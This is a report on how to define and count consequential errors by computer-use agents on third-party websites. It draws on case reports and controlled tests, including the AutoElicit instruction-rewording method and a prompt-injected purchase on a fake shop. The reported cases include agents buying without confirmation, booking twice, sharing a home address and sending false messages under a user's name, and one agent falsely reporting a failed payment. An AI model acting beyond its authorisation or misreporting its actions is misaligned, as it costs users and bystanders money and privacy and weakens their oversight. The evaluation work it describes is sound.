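# Measuring Consequential Errors by Computer-Use Agents on Third-Party Websites

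## What a consequential error is and why it differs from a coding error

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a browser or a whole desktop much as a person would, by looking at the screen or page, then clicking and typing. A browser agent is one that works only inside a browser. People use computer-use agents for errands like ordering groceries, booking a table or clearing an inbox. OpenAI released one called Operator in January 2025, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now all offer developers the parts to build their own. Many of these errands end on a third-party website, which belongs to neither the user nor the agent provider, the company that runs the agent and keeps its logs. The site's owner, which may be a shop, an airline or a clinic, keeps separate records.

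An agent's mistake on a third-party website can have effects that outlast the session. For example, an unwanted parcel may arrive, a stranger may read an email meant for someone else, or a clinic may file an incorrect form. Measuring how often this happens requires first determining which mistakes to count and where they leave a trace.

### How an agent acts on a website

An agent consists of a language model, which chooses each action, and a harness, the ordinary program that carries it out. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes how the two work in a loop. The harness sends the user's task to the model, which returns one or more actions, such as clicking at a certain point or typing text. The harness runs the actions in order and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the model returns no more actions. Google describes the same loop for its own model.

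The model can receive the page as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, a text outline that browsers maintain for screen readers. If it works from a screenshot, it has to give the pixel coordinates of each click. In the accessibility tree example in Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the outline lists a "Search" button with a reference number, and the model outputs that number instead of coordinates. Vardanyan (2025), the founder of a company with a browser agent in production, found in *Building Browser Agents* that models working from screenshots often miss the right day in a calendar widget, where each cell may be only 24 pixels across. The accessibility tree avoids that problem, but it can hide controls that a site's developers didn't label properly, and an agent relying on it may click something that a dialog box is covering. Vardanyan's system uses both screenshots and the accessibility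 tree.

Most of what the agent does in this loop, such as scrolling, opening menus or picking a colour, changes nothing outside the browser, and closing the tab would usually undo it. But when the agent clicks "Place order", the browser sends a request to the shop's server, which checks it, writes an order into the shop's database and normally starts a payment. The order then exists whatever the agent does next. An action like this, which alters something outside the agent's session, is a state-changing action. Some pages send data as the user types, before the submit button is clicked, so OpenAI tells developers to treat typing sensitive data into a form as already transmitting it.

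The agent learns what its action did from the next screenshot or the next reading of the page. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* warns developers that Claude, the company's model, sometimes acts as if an action had succeeded without checking the result. An agent can also mistake a slow page for a failed one and click again, which can leave the user with two orders.

Current agents also take more actions between looks at the screen. OpenAI's earlier tool returned one action at a time, and its replacement returns actions in batches. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI now recommends letting the model write short scripts, which can combine many actions with loops and conditions in one call. An agent can therefore fill in a form and submit it before the model has seen the completed page.

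### What counts as a consequential error

A consequential error is a state-changing action that departs from what the user wanted or authorised and makes the user or someone else lose money, time, privacy or standing. This is close to what OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for that product, calls a model mistake, which is an action that doesn't match the user's intent and causes some harm, from a typo in a sent email to a large transfer to the wrong party. OpenAI separated these mistakes from harmful tasks that users request and from attacks by hostile websites. A count of consequential errors must also exclude those tasks and attacks, along with plain task failures and false reports.

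In a plain task failure, the agent meets a login wall or finds the shoes out of stock, and tells the user so. The user has lost a little time, but the shop's records haven't changed. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic grader for recorded agent sessions, which scores this situation as a failed outcome with full marks for conduct. An agent that stops to ask for permission it already has does not get full marks for conduct, but this is also a plain failure because nothing outside the session has changed.

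Harm that the user asked for falls outside the definition because the agent has not departed from what the user wanted. If a user has an agent send an abusive message, the recipient is worse off, but the problem is misuse, and a perfectly accurate agent would make it worse.

Manipulation by a malicious page is harder to separate from ordinary mistakes. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) recounts a test in which researchers asked Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet entered the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. A real customer would have lost money. How often this happens depends on how many fraudsters are active and how well they target agents, so a total that combined these cases with ordinary mistakes would rise and fall with crime. The two are easier to tell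 apart in a laboratory than in a shop's database, where an order caused by hidden text can look exactly like one caused by a misread page.

A false report changes no record by itself, so it should be counted as a false statement, not as a consequential error. It can still harm the user, who may turn up at a full restaurant because the agent said it had booked a table when it had not. Rosset and colleagues have one category for false reports of actions that the agent could have performed, and another for false reports of actions with no evidence that they were possible. A false report can also accompany a consequential error. If the agent orders the wrong item and reports ordering the right one, the order is the consequential error and the report delays its discovery.

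In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study unsafe behaviour that arises from harmless instructions, and they too exclude attacks and harmful requests. But they also exclude what they call general mistakes, such as clicking Delete when the agent correctly understood that the user wanted to keep the file, because they think more capable models will probably stop making them. This is sensible in a study of whether agents respect their users' intentions, but not in a count of losses, since the user loses the file either way. Consequential errors therefore include both unsafe behaviour and general mistakes, whether the agent missed a click, misread a page or did more than it was asked to do.

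### Three cases that test the definition

An agent makes a consequential error when it buys the right shoes in the wrong size. If the user asked for size 42 and the agent ordered 43, the order clearly contradicts the instruction, and the user at least has the trouble of returning the shoes. Rosset and colleagues classify such errors as wrong values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 users for *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*. One post describes a similar error with dates, in which an agent looking for flights on the 19th and 26th selected the 18th and 27th. This would be a consequential error if the agent bought the tickets, but a plain failure if it only searched. The shoe case is harder if the user never mentioned a size. The agent should have asked, and the shoes still do not fit, so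 this is also a consequential error. But only the user knows that the order is wrong, because no written instruction contradicts it.

The second case is a form sent with a guessed answer. Zhang and colleagues report that an agent without the user's address may type the word "example" into the address field. OpenAI's guide forbids guessing sensitive data and allows the agent to use only values that the user has supplied or explicitly authorised. Suppose a form asks whether the applicant smokes, and the agent guesses no. If the guess is right, the agent has still gone beyond what the user authorised, but nobody has lost anything, so this is a near miss under the definition. If the guess is wrong, the loss may appear months later, when an insurer disputes a claim, and it may fall on somebody who never used the agent. The error can therefore remain in a third party's files for a long time before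 anyone could count it.

In the third case, the item is unavailable and the agent buys something similar without telling the user. Rosset and colleagues call this unauthorised substitution. Whether it is an error depends on the exact instruction. In one of their examples, the user asks for organic blueberries or, if there are none, ordinary ones. An agent that buys ordinary ones because there are no organic ones has followed that instruction, but the same purchase would be an error if the user had asked only for organic. Telling the user afterwards does not make a substitution authorised, though it may reduce the harm if there is still time to cancel. If the user would have accepted the replacement anyway, the agent has still departed from the instruction but has caused no harm.

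The cost requirement also excludes trivial changes. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to compare delivery times for a vehicle part but also added the part to the shopping cart. They mark the session as a failure because nobody requested the item. Adding an item to a cart changes the shop's records, but the cost is negligible unless someone later buys the item by accident.

So the definition leaves room for judgement even when all the facts are known. Rosset and colleagues had pairs of people review complete recordings of 106 agent tasks and decide whether each had succeeded, which is a simpler question than whether an error was consequential. The reviewers disagreed on 22 of the tasks. Any published rate will depend partly on who judged the errors and how forgiving they assumed the user was.

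### A wrong line of code and a wrong order

AI agents also write software, and their coding errors are comparatively easy to study. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to raise a shop's threshold for free delivery from 40 to 50 euros, and the agent writes 500. The agent commits the change to a repository, a store of files under a version control system such as Git. The commit records the author, the time and the difference between the old and new files, called a diff, so a reviewer can see that 500 replaced 40. Before anyone accepts the change, developers can run the project's tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should. If the mistake still gets through, a single revert command creates a new commit that restores the old line.

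All of this is stored in one place that the user controls, and a researcher could go through it commit by commit a year later. Tests catch only what somebody thought to test, and the user may be listed as the author of a line that an agent wrote, but the evidence is still there to examine.

Suppose the same user asks a browser agent to order running shoes in size 42, and the agent orders size 43. Four records contain information about the mistake, and each lacks something the others include.

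| Record | Who normally holds it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction, "size 42" | The user and the agent provider | What the shop accepted |
| The click on "43" | Whoever runs the browser session | Whether the server accepted the order that followed |
| The order for size 43 | The shop | The instruction, and often the fact that an agent chose the size |
| The charge | The bank or card company | The size, and usually the item |

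The agent provider comes closest to seeing the whole error, because a screenshot of the checkout page will often show the size. But the provider must have kept the screenshot, and somebody must compare it with the instruction. The company that made the model may have less of this evidence. When a developer builds an agent with Anthropic's computer use tool, the developer is the agent provider, and the screenshots, clicks and keystrokes stay in the developer's own environment. Anthropic's browser tool can list the requests the browser sent and the server's status codes, but this function is off by default. A session log can therefore record that the agent clicked a button without recording anything about the shop's reply.

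The order also lacks anything like a test. Agentic AI Wiki, an anonymous site with little authority, argues persuasively that the nearest substitute, taking another screenshot and asking the model whether the right thing happened, relies on the same perception that may have caused the mistake. OpenAI's current documentation contains an exception. A sample agent makes a visitor badge for someone called Mira, and an ordinary script then reads the page and raises an error unless it finds the words "Badge ready: Mira". This works because the developer wrote both the page and the check. The developer doesn't control a shop's page, and the shop may later move the size or show it only in a confirmation email.

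Checking afterwards from a recording has a similar limit. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that searches recorded agent sessions for evidence that each requirement of the task was met, and abstains when the recording contains none. A code reviewer who lacks evidence can run the program again, but repeating an agent's shoe order to check it would buy a second pair.

Undoing the order also differs from reverting code. The user can cancel it, send the shoes back or ask for an exchange. Each of these is a compensating action, which offsets the earlier action without restoring the earlier state. The user still loses time and perhaps postage, and the shop sets the rules for refunds and cancellations. A message sent to the wrong person is worse, because once the recipient has read it, an apology cannot undo that.

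The contrast has limits, because coding errors can also do lasting harm. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that ways of acting differ in how much damage they can do and in how easily people can audit them or roll them back. They argue that a terminal command is often easier to audit than a click but usually carries more direct authority over files and networks. Once the faulty delivery threshold is live, customers may pay charges they did not owe, and reverting the commit repairs the program without refunding them. If a coding agent deletes rows from a live database, no diff records the deletion, and only a backup will bring the rows back. Jones and colleagues describe a system administration task in which an agent had to create one restricted account on a computer and, in the process, switched on password login for every account. The old setting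 is easy to restore, but restoring it does not undo any break-in that happened before someone noticed.

Some websites, however, work much like a repository. The owner of a shared document with a version history can see what an agent changed and restore the old text, and some shops allow free cancellation for an hour. The important difference is whether the change stays in a system that the user controls and that preserves the earlier state. Code usually spends some time in such a system before it affects anyone, whereas an order reaches the other party as soon as the server accepts it.

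### Confirmation prompts

Because errors are hard to correct after that moment, agent providers try to put a check before it. One such check is a confirmation prompt, in which the agent asks the user to approve a state-changing action before taking it. In one of OpenAI's examples for Operator, the agent drafts an email asking for a password reset and then asks the user whether to send it. If the agent has made a mistake, the user has a chance to stop it before it takes effect. OpenAI chose which actions need such safeguards based on how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it.

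OpenAI's later guide for developers divides actions more finely. The user should take over for the last step of a password change. The agent should always ask immediately before it deletes data, sends or posts something in the user's name, or confirms a payment. For other steps, such as logging in to a site that the user asked it to visit or uploading a file, permission in the original instruction is enough. OpenAI advises against asking early. The agent should do as much safe work as it can, pause at the risky step, and explain the action and its risk. It may combine several imminent actions in one prompt if they are well defined.

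A permission prompt can come from the model or from the harness. OpenAI aimed to have Operator's model ask for permission, so an action can go ahead without a prompt if the model fails to recognise it as risky. A developer can instead write a rule into the harness that holds back every action of a certain type. Anthropic tells developers to check before each individual action in a batch, because one batch can complete a multistep action within a single turn. In the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding agent, a separate classifier model decides most permission prompts in place of the user.

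The confirmation log is the agent provider's record of the prompts shown to users and the answers they gave. Searching it for refusals can turn up some errors, since a user who refuses an order may have spotted something wrong with it, but this misses errors in orders that users approved. If the prompt describes an order only as "these running shoes" for 90 euros, the user has little chance to notice that the size is wrong, and the approval is logged like any other.

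Knowing how often an agent orders the wrong shoes is more useful for making decisions than knowing that it can. Users who knew how often each task goes wrong could hand over the weekly groceries and keep booking their own flights. Agent providers have to decide which actions need a confirmation prompt, and prompts burden users. People in Zhang and colleagues' interviews complained that with the slow operation and constant confirmations they might as well do the task themselves. Shops and banks need to estimate how many returns and complaints to expect as more orders come from agents. All of them need errors as a share of exposure, the number of state-changing actions that agents take, because ten wrong orders in a hundred is a much higher error rate than ten in a million. Before releasing Operator, OpenAI measured a baseline rate of mistakes to see how much its safeguards had to reduce it.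 Outside such tests, the number of actions is usually missing, and in 2026 Jones and colleagues still described the study of unintended behaviour in computer-use agents as largely anecdotal.

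## Case reports from deployed agents

Most public evidence of agents' mistakes comes from users who experienced them. In the strongest case reports, the agent provider admitted the mistake. Others rest on a user's screenshots, and some of the purchases users complained about may never have happened.

### Operator buys eggs

In February 2025, Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler publicized an early failure, according to AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* He had spent a week testing OpenAI's Operator. In his column, reprinted by the NZ Herald, he describes asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He gave it his address and the logins for his grocery delivery services, without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

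Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a delivery site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it he was fine with adding more eggs to check the final price. Operator then switched to Instacart, another delivery service, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and a tip and fees brought the total to about $31.

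This was a consequential error under any definition, because Fowler had asked only for a search and was charged for an order. His remark about adding eggs gave Operator some latitude, but only to check a price on a different site. Operator also broke OpenAI's rule, stated in *Introducing Operator*, that the agent should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why it "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The word "occasionally" suggests that OpenAI knew of other cases, though the company gave no number.

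Fowler could reconstruct only part of what happened. Operator reported a total of $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees. He learned about the purchase from the card company, and a confirmation log would not have helped him because Operator never asked him to confirm. In the same week, Operator missed a minus sign and misread a $13 monthly saving on his internet bill as a plan that cost $13. Fowler caught that error by looking at the browser window, and it cost him nothing.

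### Muse and the Marketplace buyer

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can act across a user's apps, in September 2026. Muse can open a browser and fill in forms, but it can also reach some apps through connections the user sets up, so not everything it does is strictly computer use. Late that month Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who regularly reviews consumer technology, let it manage his Facebook Marketplace listings. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes an interview in which Robb said he went into the experiment "like a guinea pig".

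Robb was selling a computer keyboard on Marketplace, and Meta's Muse accepted a buyer's offer that Robb later called a lowball price. When the buyer asked for the address, Muse gave him Robb's home address and agreed to a pickup. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) takes the rest of the account from a screenshot that Robb posted. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 in the evening and sent several messages. At 9:27 Muse answered from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologized to the buyer from Robb's account and offered to try again another day. Robb learned of all this late that night, when Muse told him.

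The times come from Muse's own message to Robb, which is a weak source, given that Operator misreported its own grocery bill. But the visit itself seems well established, because Sataua reports that Robb and the buyer later made amends.

It is much less clear what Robb had permitted. He had certainly authorised Muse to handle his listings, which must include answering buyers. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports that this was for one day. Robb says he had not agreed to the price, the pickup or the sharing of his address. David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, replied publicly that the company had investigated similar reports and consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb answered that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer had already arrived.

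Sood (2026) argues in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that neither statement settles the matter. Singleton was describing earlier cases, and Robb's screenshots cannot show that Muse overstepped a permission. Robb might have given a standing permission that covered the sale without realising how broad it was, or Muse might have interpreted a loose instruction too broadly. Meta later contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong, but Sataua's article, published three weeks after the first reports, contains no finding from the company.

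Meta's description of Muse leaves the same gap. Travolution's *Meta launches Muse, a general‑purpose personal AI agent set to impact travel* reports that, at launch, Muse was to seek approval before sending any email or confirming any purchase. Those rules do not cover a chat message to a Marketplace buyer. Meta also says that Muse checks with users before sensitive actions, which should cover giving a stranger a home address if Muse recognises that as sensitive.

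The 9:27 message was a consequential error, whoever is right about Muse's permission to sell. Even if Robb had told Muse to sell to anyone at any price, he was not there to hand over the keyboard and had no reason to want the buyer to think he was. The message was false, it went out under his name, and the buyer waited another eleven minutes after receiving it.

Much of the harm from this mistake fell on the buyer, who lost an evening to a wasted trip. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that he used Muse. A survey of Muse users would not have reached him, and he had no Muse session in which to report a problem. He rated the seller, but a negative rating on Marketplace counts against Robb, not Muse. An error count based on users' complaints would therefore include Robb's embarrassment but leave out the harm to the buyer.

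Meta was unusually well placed to find out what happened because it runs both Muse and Marketplace. It could in principle compare Robb's instructions and approvals with the buyer's messages and the rating. If Robb had listed the keyboard on another company's site, Meta would have had Muse's side of the exchange at best, and the other company would have held the rating and any complaint from the buyer.

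A company that owns both records may still fail to connect them, though. Bot Mutiny's *Man Sues Meta After Muse AI Agent Linked Pages Disabled* (2026) summarises a 404 Media report about Joe Thomas, a business owner in South Carolina who gave Muse access to his company's Facebook pages. According to the report, Meta's content moderation then disabled the pages on suspicion that the agent was a hacker. Thomas sued Meta in November 2026, claiming that he had lost at least $25,000 worth of work. If his account is right, Meta's moderation failed to recognise Meta's own agent. This would not count as a consequential error by Muse, since Thomas had wanted it to run the pages, but it suggests that even a single firm may struggle to match an agent's actions with its website's records.

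### Complaints from inside Meta

On 18 November 2026 Reuters published a much larger set of complaints, all from Meta staff. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) draws on more than two dozen internal posts, many from a group where employees report problems to the team that builds Muse. Employees wrote that Muse had sent them messages about childcare requests they had not made, product orders they had not placed and bank balances that were not theirs. One man was using Muse to get weather and tide information for fishing when it also listed his supposed balances at two financial firms, to the cent. He had never discussed banking with it and feared the balances were somebody else's.

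Another employee reported that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She did not remember giving Muse access to it. A colleague explained that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Reuters then tried to reproduce the behaviour with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. Muse read Signal messages through notifications on an Android phone and through accessibility and screenshot tools on a Mac, but the same requests failed on an iPhone. Reading a message changes nothing outside the agent's session, so a count of consequential errors would leave out this privacy failure. It is also one of the few cases here that outsiders have reproduced.

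Meta called the examples isolated incidents. Its spokesperson said that many of the apparent account mix-ups were hallucinations, in which a model makes things up, and that the company had already addressed them. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team had told colleagues that built-in prompts, meant to engage users between sessions, appeared to be causing the invented messages. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) also reports that, according to Meta, staff use different versions of Muse from the public's, including functions that nobody else can use. Customers may therefore see different faults, or see them at a different rate, but not necessarily fewer of them. The Signal tests indicated that at least one of the problems could affect other people.

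Orders that users say they never placed are the hardest cases for anyone trying to count errors. Suppose an employee receives a message about an order for headphones and complains that she never bought any. Muse may have invented the order, in which case no shop has a record of it and she has lost only a few minutes. The order may belong to another user, whose private information has leaked. Or Muse may have bought the headphones on her account without asking, which is the only one of the three that is a consequential error of the kind Fowler suffered. Her complaint would read much the same in each case, so telling them apart would take other evidence, such as the shop's order records or her card statement. Ma describes the out-of-context messages as confirmed hallucinations, but Reuters, whose reporting Ma's article relies on, could not establish whether the bank balances and other sensitive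 details were real.

Other posts seem to describe real events. In *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026), an employee reports that Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If so, Muse submitted a booking with a definite cost, and the usual compensating action, cancelling for a refund, was not available by default. The public evidence is one employee's post, which does not include the instruction or any prompt that Muse may have shown. Stripe, whose Link service handles payments for Muse, says that users are asked in the chat to approve the total of every purchase. If the booking went through Link, Meta's records should contain either an approval that the employee had forgotten or misunderstood, or a payment made without approval.

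An agent can also make a booking and then report that it failed. In September 2026 a journalist described such a case in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. The details come from Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a French summary that AI agents wrote and no person read before publication, so they need some caution. The journalist wanted two nights at a hotel in Santa Monica. Muse reported that the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, but the charge had gone through. When shown a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a confirmation number, but it had booked the stay twice. Hotel staff cancelled one of the bookings, which saved the journalist a second bill of just over $400.

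A user who trusted Muse's first message would have had no reason to complain and might have discovered the duplicate only at the hotel desk. Complaint counts can therefore be too high because agents report purchases they didn't make and too low because they fail to report ones they did, and these errors may not cancel out.

### What a case can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Fowler's column reported that Operator bought eggs without asking him, which showed that it did not always ask before buying, and OpenAI did not argue otherwise. The column also explains how the error happened. Fowler had left saved cards where the agent could use them, although it was only supposed to search, and it skipped its confirmation prompt while he was away from the screen. An engineer can use that information without knowing how often the failure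 happens.

The harm in the Marketplace case had a different cause. Each of Muse's messages was ordinary for a seller to write, but Muse sent them when the seller did not know about the meeting. A safeguard that checked only for payments would have missed the whole exchange. The Signal tests are more informative than either case because the testers could vary the device and see which permission Muse was using.

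The strength of a case as evidence depends largely on who has confirmed it. OpenAI admitted the egg purchase, and a card company had recorded it. Meta has not accepted Robb's account of the permissions, and its claim that earlier complaints were unfounded is hard to assess without knowing how many there were or what the users had approved. Even if Muse "asked for permission", it could still have made an error, because users can approve mistakes.

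### Who reports errors

Almost everyone in these cases writes about technology or works on it. Fowler and the journalist at The Information were testing agents for their publications, and Robb makes content about consumer products. The complaints Reuters saw came from employees of the company that built the agent, many of whom had a dedicated place to post them. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her* reports that the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab had to rush to stop an agent from deleting her inbox, which she called a "rookie mistake". Thomas, who sells epoxy countertops, is the exception, and his case became public through a lawsuit.

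Reviewers differ from ordinary users in ways that affect both how often errors occur and how often they are reported. A reviewer may give an agent unusual freedom to see what it will do, which makes errors more likely, but may also watch it more closely and stop some errors before they take effect. When something does go wrong, a reviewer has an audience and a professional reason to describe it, unlike an ordinary user whose agent chose a slightly more expensive brand of milk.

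Before an error becomes a published case, somebody has to notice it, connect it with the agent and think it worth reporting. A wrong answer on a medical form can go unnoticed for years. A person who receives a misdirected email may notice at once but blame the sender rather than the agent. Most small overcharges go unreported because complaining isn't worth the time. Fowler's purchase became a published case because a phone alert revealed it and the price of the eggs was absurd. If Operator had bought the $5.99 eggs without asking, it would have broken the same rule, but the story would have been much less likely to spread.

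The number of genuine cases that become public is roughly the number of state-changing actions an agent takes, multiplied by its error rate and by the share of errors that people report. Suppose two agents each take a million such actions. The first gets one in 1,000 wrong, and its users publicise 1% of the resulting 1,000 errors. The second gets one in 10,000 wrong, and its users publicise 10% of the resulting 100 errors. Both agents produce ten public cases, although the first is ten times as error-prone. For real agents, the public cases don't show how many actions the agent took or what share of its errors people reported.

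Dividing the number of posts that Reuters reviewed by Muse's more than 10 million downloads would not give a valid error rate either. The posts came from employees, some of whom used versions unavailable to the public, and the count includes only those that Reuters saw. Downloads also don't measure how many actions Muse takes, since one user may let it send fifty messages a day and another may never open it again.

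Changes over time are just as hard to infer from cases. Robb's story appeared the month Muse launched, when any mishap was news. At least four outlets covered it, so a tally that didn't remove duplicates would count the same incident at least four times. As agents become familiar, editors will probably lose interest in errors like a wrong grocery order, and published cases could become rarer while errors become more common.

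## Controlled tests by providers and researchers

A controlled test, unlike a case report, has a known number of attempts. The tester writes the instructions, runs the agent on all of them and counts the errors, including those no user would have noticed or reported. The result still depends heavily on which tasks the tester chose and what the tester counted as an error.

### OpenAI's test of Operator

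Before releasing Operator in January 2025, OpenAI ran the model without its safeguards on 100 prompts. The prompts resembled tasks that the company expected users to set, such as making purchases and managing email. OpenAI found 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and a user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. It described the other five as to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

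- an email to the wrong recipient
- two incorrect bulk removals of email labels
- a medication reminder with the wrong date
- a wrong item in a food delivery order

The reminder is only one line in a calendar, but a user who relied on it could have missed a dose.

With only 100 prompts, the error rates are imprecise. If each error came from a different prompt, the 95% Wilson intervals, which allow for chance, for the true rates on such prompts are about 8% to 21% for all errors (13 in the sample) and about 2% to 11% for serious errors (five in the sample). These intervals don't allow for the possibility that OpenAI guessed wrong about what people would ask Operator to do.

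These are rates per prompt, not per state-changing action. Clearing out an inbox can take dozens of state-changing actions, while checking a price takes none. OpenAI did not publish the number of actions, so nobody can convert its 13% into a rate per order or per email. The rates also don't measure realised errors, because the model ran without the confirmation prompts that would have let a user stop some of the errors.

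### How often agents ask first

OpenAI then tested how reliably the finished version of Operator asked for approval. On 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. This measure, called confirmation recall, is unaffected by unnecessary prompts, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

OpenAI also reported that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but it did not show how it calculated this. A recall of 92% would produce that figure if users caught nearly every mistake they were asked to confirm. If they caught only half, confirmations would stop about 46% of mistakes. The reduction therefore depends as much on whether users notice errors as on whether the agent asks for confirmation.

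The calculation also assumes that an agent is as likely to ask for approval before a mistake as before a correct action, but it may ask less often before a mistake. Geoffrey Fowler had told Operator only to search for eggs when it bought them, and an agent that has lost track of such an instruction may also fail to recognize that the purchase needs approval.

OpenAI repeated the test on later agents. In May 2025, it replaced Operator's original GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3 (OpenAI, 2025). The new version scored 94% and asked before every financial transaction in the test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published that July, covers a successor that combined Operator's browser with research tools and a terminal. It also gives new, lower figures for both versions of Operator.

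| Agent | Confirmation recall as first reported | Confirmation recall in the July 2025 card |
|---|---|---|
| Operator with GPT-4o | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator with o3 | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 91.0% |

The scores of the two older agents fell by one to two points between reports, and ChatGPT agent's July score differs from each of theirs by no more than that. The figures therefore can't show which of the three asks most reliably. OpenAI calls the 91.0% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were false negatives, which presumably means that the agent had asked and the grader missed it.

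OpenAI scored three critical kinds of action separately. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 100.0% of permission edits (for example, on a shared document), 99.9% of high-stakes messages and 100.0% of financial transactions. If it did as well in ordinary use, purchases made without confirmation, like Fowler's eggs, would have become very rare.

OpenAI did not give the number of trials behind these scores. Even an agent with a perfect score on 50 transactions could still skip the prompt up to 7% of the time. In a related test, OpenAI staff manually tested the agent on eight tasks with a high risk of sharing sensitive data by mistake. The agent passed all eight, but by the same calculation its true failure rate could have been almost a third.

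### GPT-6 Astra and the confirmation policy

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) has separate sections on accidental data destruction and on user confirmations during computer use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) connects the two by comparing how often things go wrong with and without a confirmation policy. The policy, which users get by default, is a set of instructions telling the agent when it must stop and get the user's approval.

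OpenAI ran its models in realistic workplace applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. It designed the tasks to invite mistakes, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe way to finish. The table gives the percentage of bad outcomes for GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Outcome | Sol without policy | Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
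|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised external message | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The policy cut Sol's bad outcomes by more than half and its unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. With Astra, the overall rate of bad outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and data leaks rose slightly. Without the number of tasks, readers can't tell whether either change was more than chance. The most likely explanation for the smaller effect is that Astra already avoids most of the mistakes that the policy prevented in Sol. OpenAI's 2025 claim that confirmations remove about 90% of the risk therefore can't be assumed to hold for a newer model.

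Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests, even when instructed to ask before buying. OpenAI designed these tests to be confusing, and ChatGPT agent's perfect score on transactions a year earlier came from a different test. An agent with high recall on straightforward purchases may do worse when it's unclear which purchase the user has approved.

Later in September, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and have their own cloud computer and browser. On an even harder selection of workplace tasks, dots produced severe misaligned outcomes 0.84% of the time. They had more trouble when several tasks followed one another in the same environment. The agent's permissions often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and the agent had to infer them from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. Dots exceeded their permissions in 8.6%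 of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI rated these violations as moderate, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one or editing a shared document, and found no severe ones. In another test, OpenAI explicitly changed the agent's permissions partway through a task, and dots responded correctly in all 17 cases. Agents seem to have more trouble with unstated limits than with explicit ones, and a test made of single prompts, like the one for Operator, would miss errors that build up over a day's work.

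OpenAI has also tried to measure how often Astra misbehaves on ordinary work. It had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that employees had given to earlier models, while another model simulated the computer's responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the tasks (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. This rate can't be compared directly with the 3.0% from the workplace tests, because these tasks involved code instead of websites and the monitor counted only severe behaviour. But much of the gap probably comes from the choice of tasks, since employees wrote the coding tasks to get work done, while OpenAI designed the workplace tests to cause mistakes. Both figures come from tests that OpenAI designed, and they cover only its own models.

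### Rewording instructions until the agent does harm

Some academic researchers search for instructions that make an agent fail. Jones and colleagues built AutoElicit to automate this search. It starts from 66 harmless tasks in OSWorld, a widely used set of computer tasks that run on a virtual machine. For each task, a language model proposes a harm the agent could plausibly cause along the way, then rewords the instruction slightly to make that harm more likely. Other models check that the new wording is still harmless and sounds like a real request. This produced 361 starting variations, which the researchers call seeds.

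The agent under test then carries out the reworded instruction. One model summarises what the agent did, and another judges whether it caused harm. If the agent caused none, AutoElicit rewrites the instruction based on what happened and tries again, up to ten times for each seed. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, eventually caused harm on up to 72.5% of the seeds for operating system tasks and up to 60.8% of those for tasks involving several applications. The figures for Operator were 81.6% and 67.8%.

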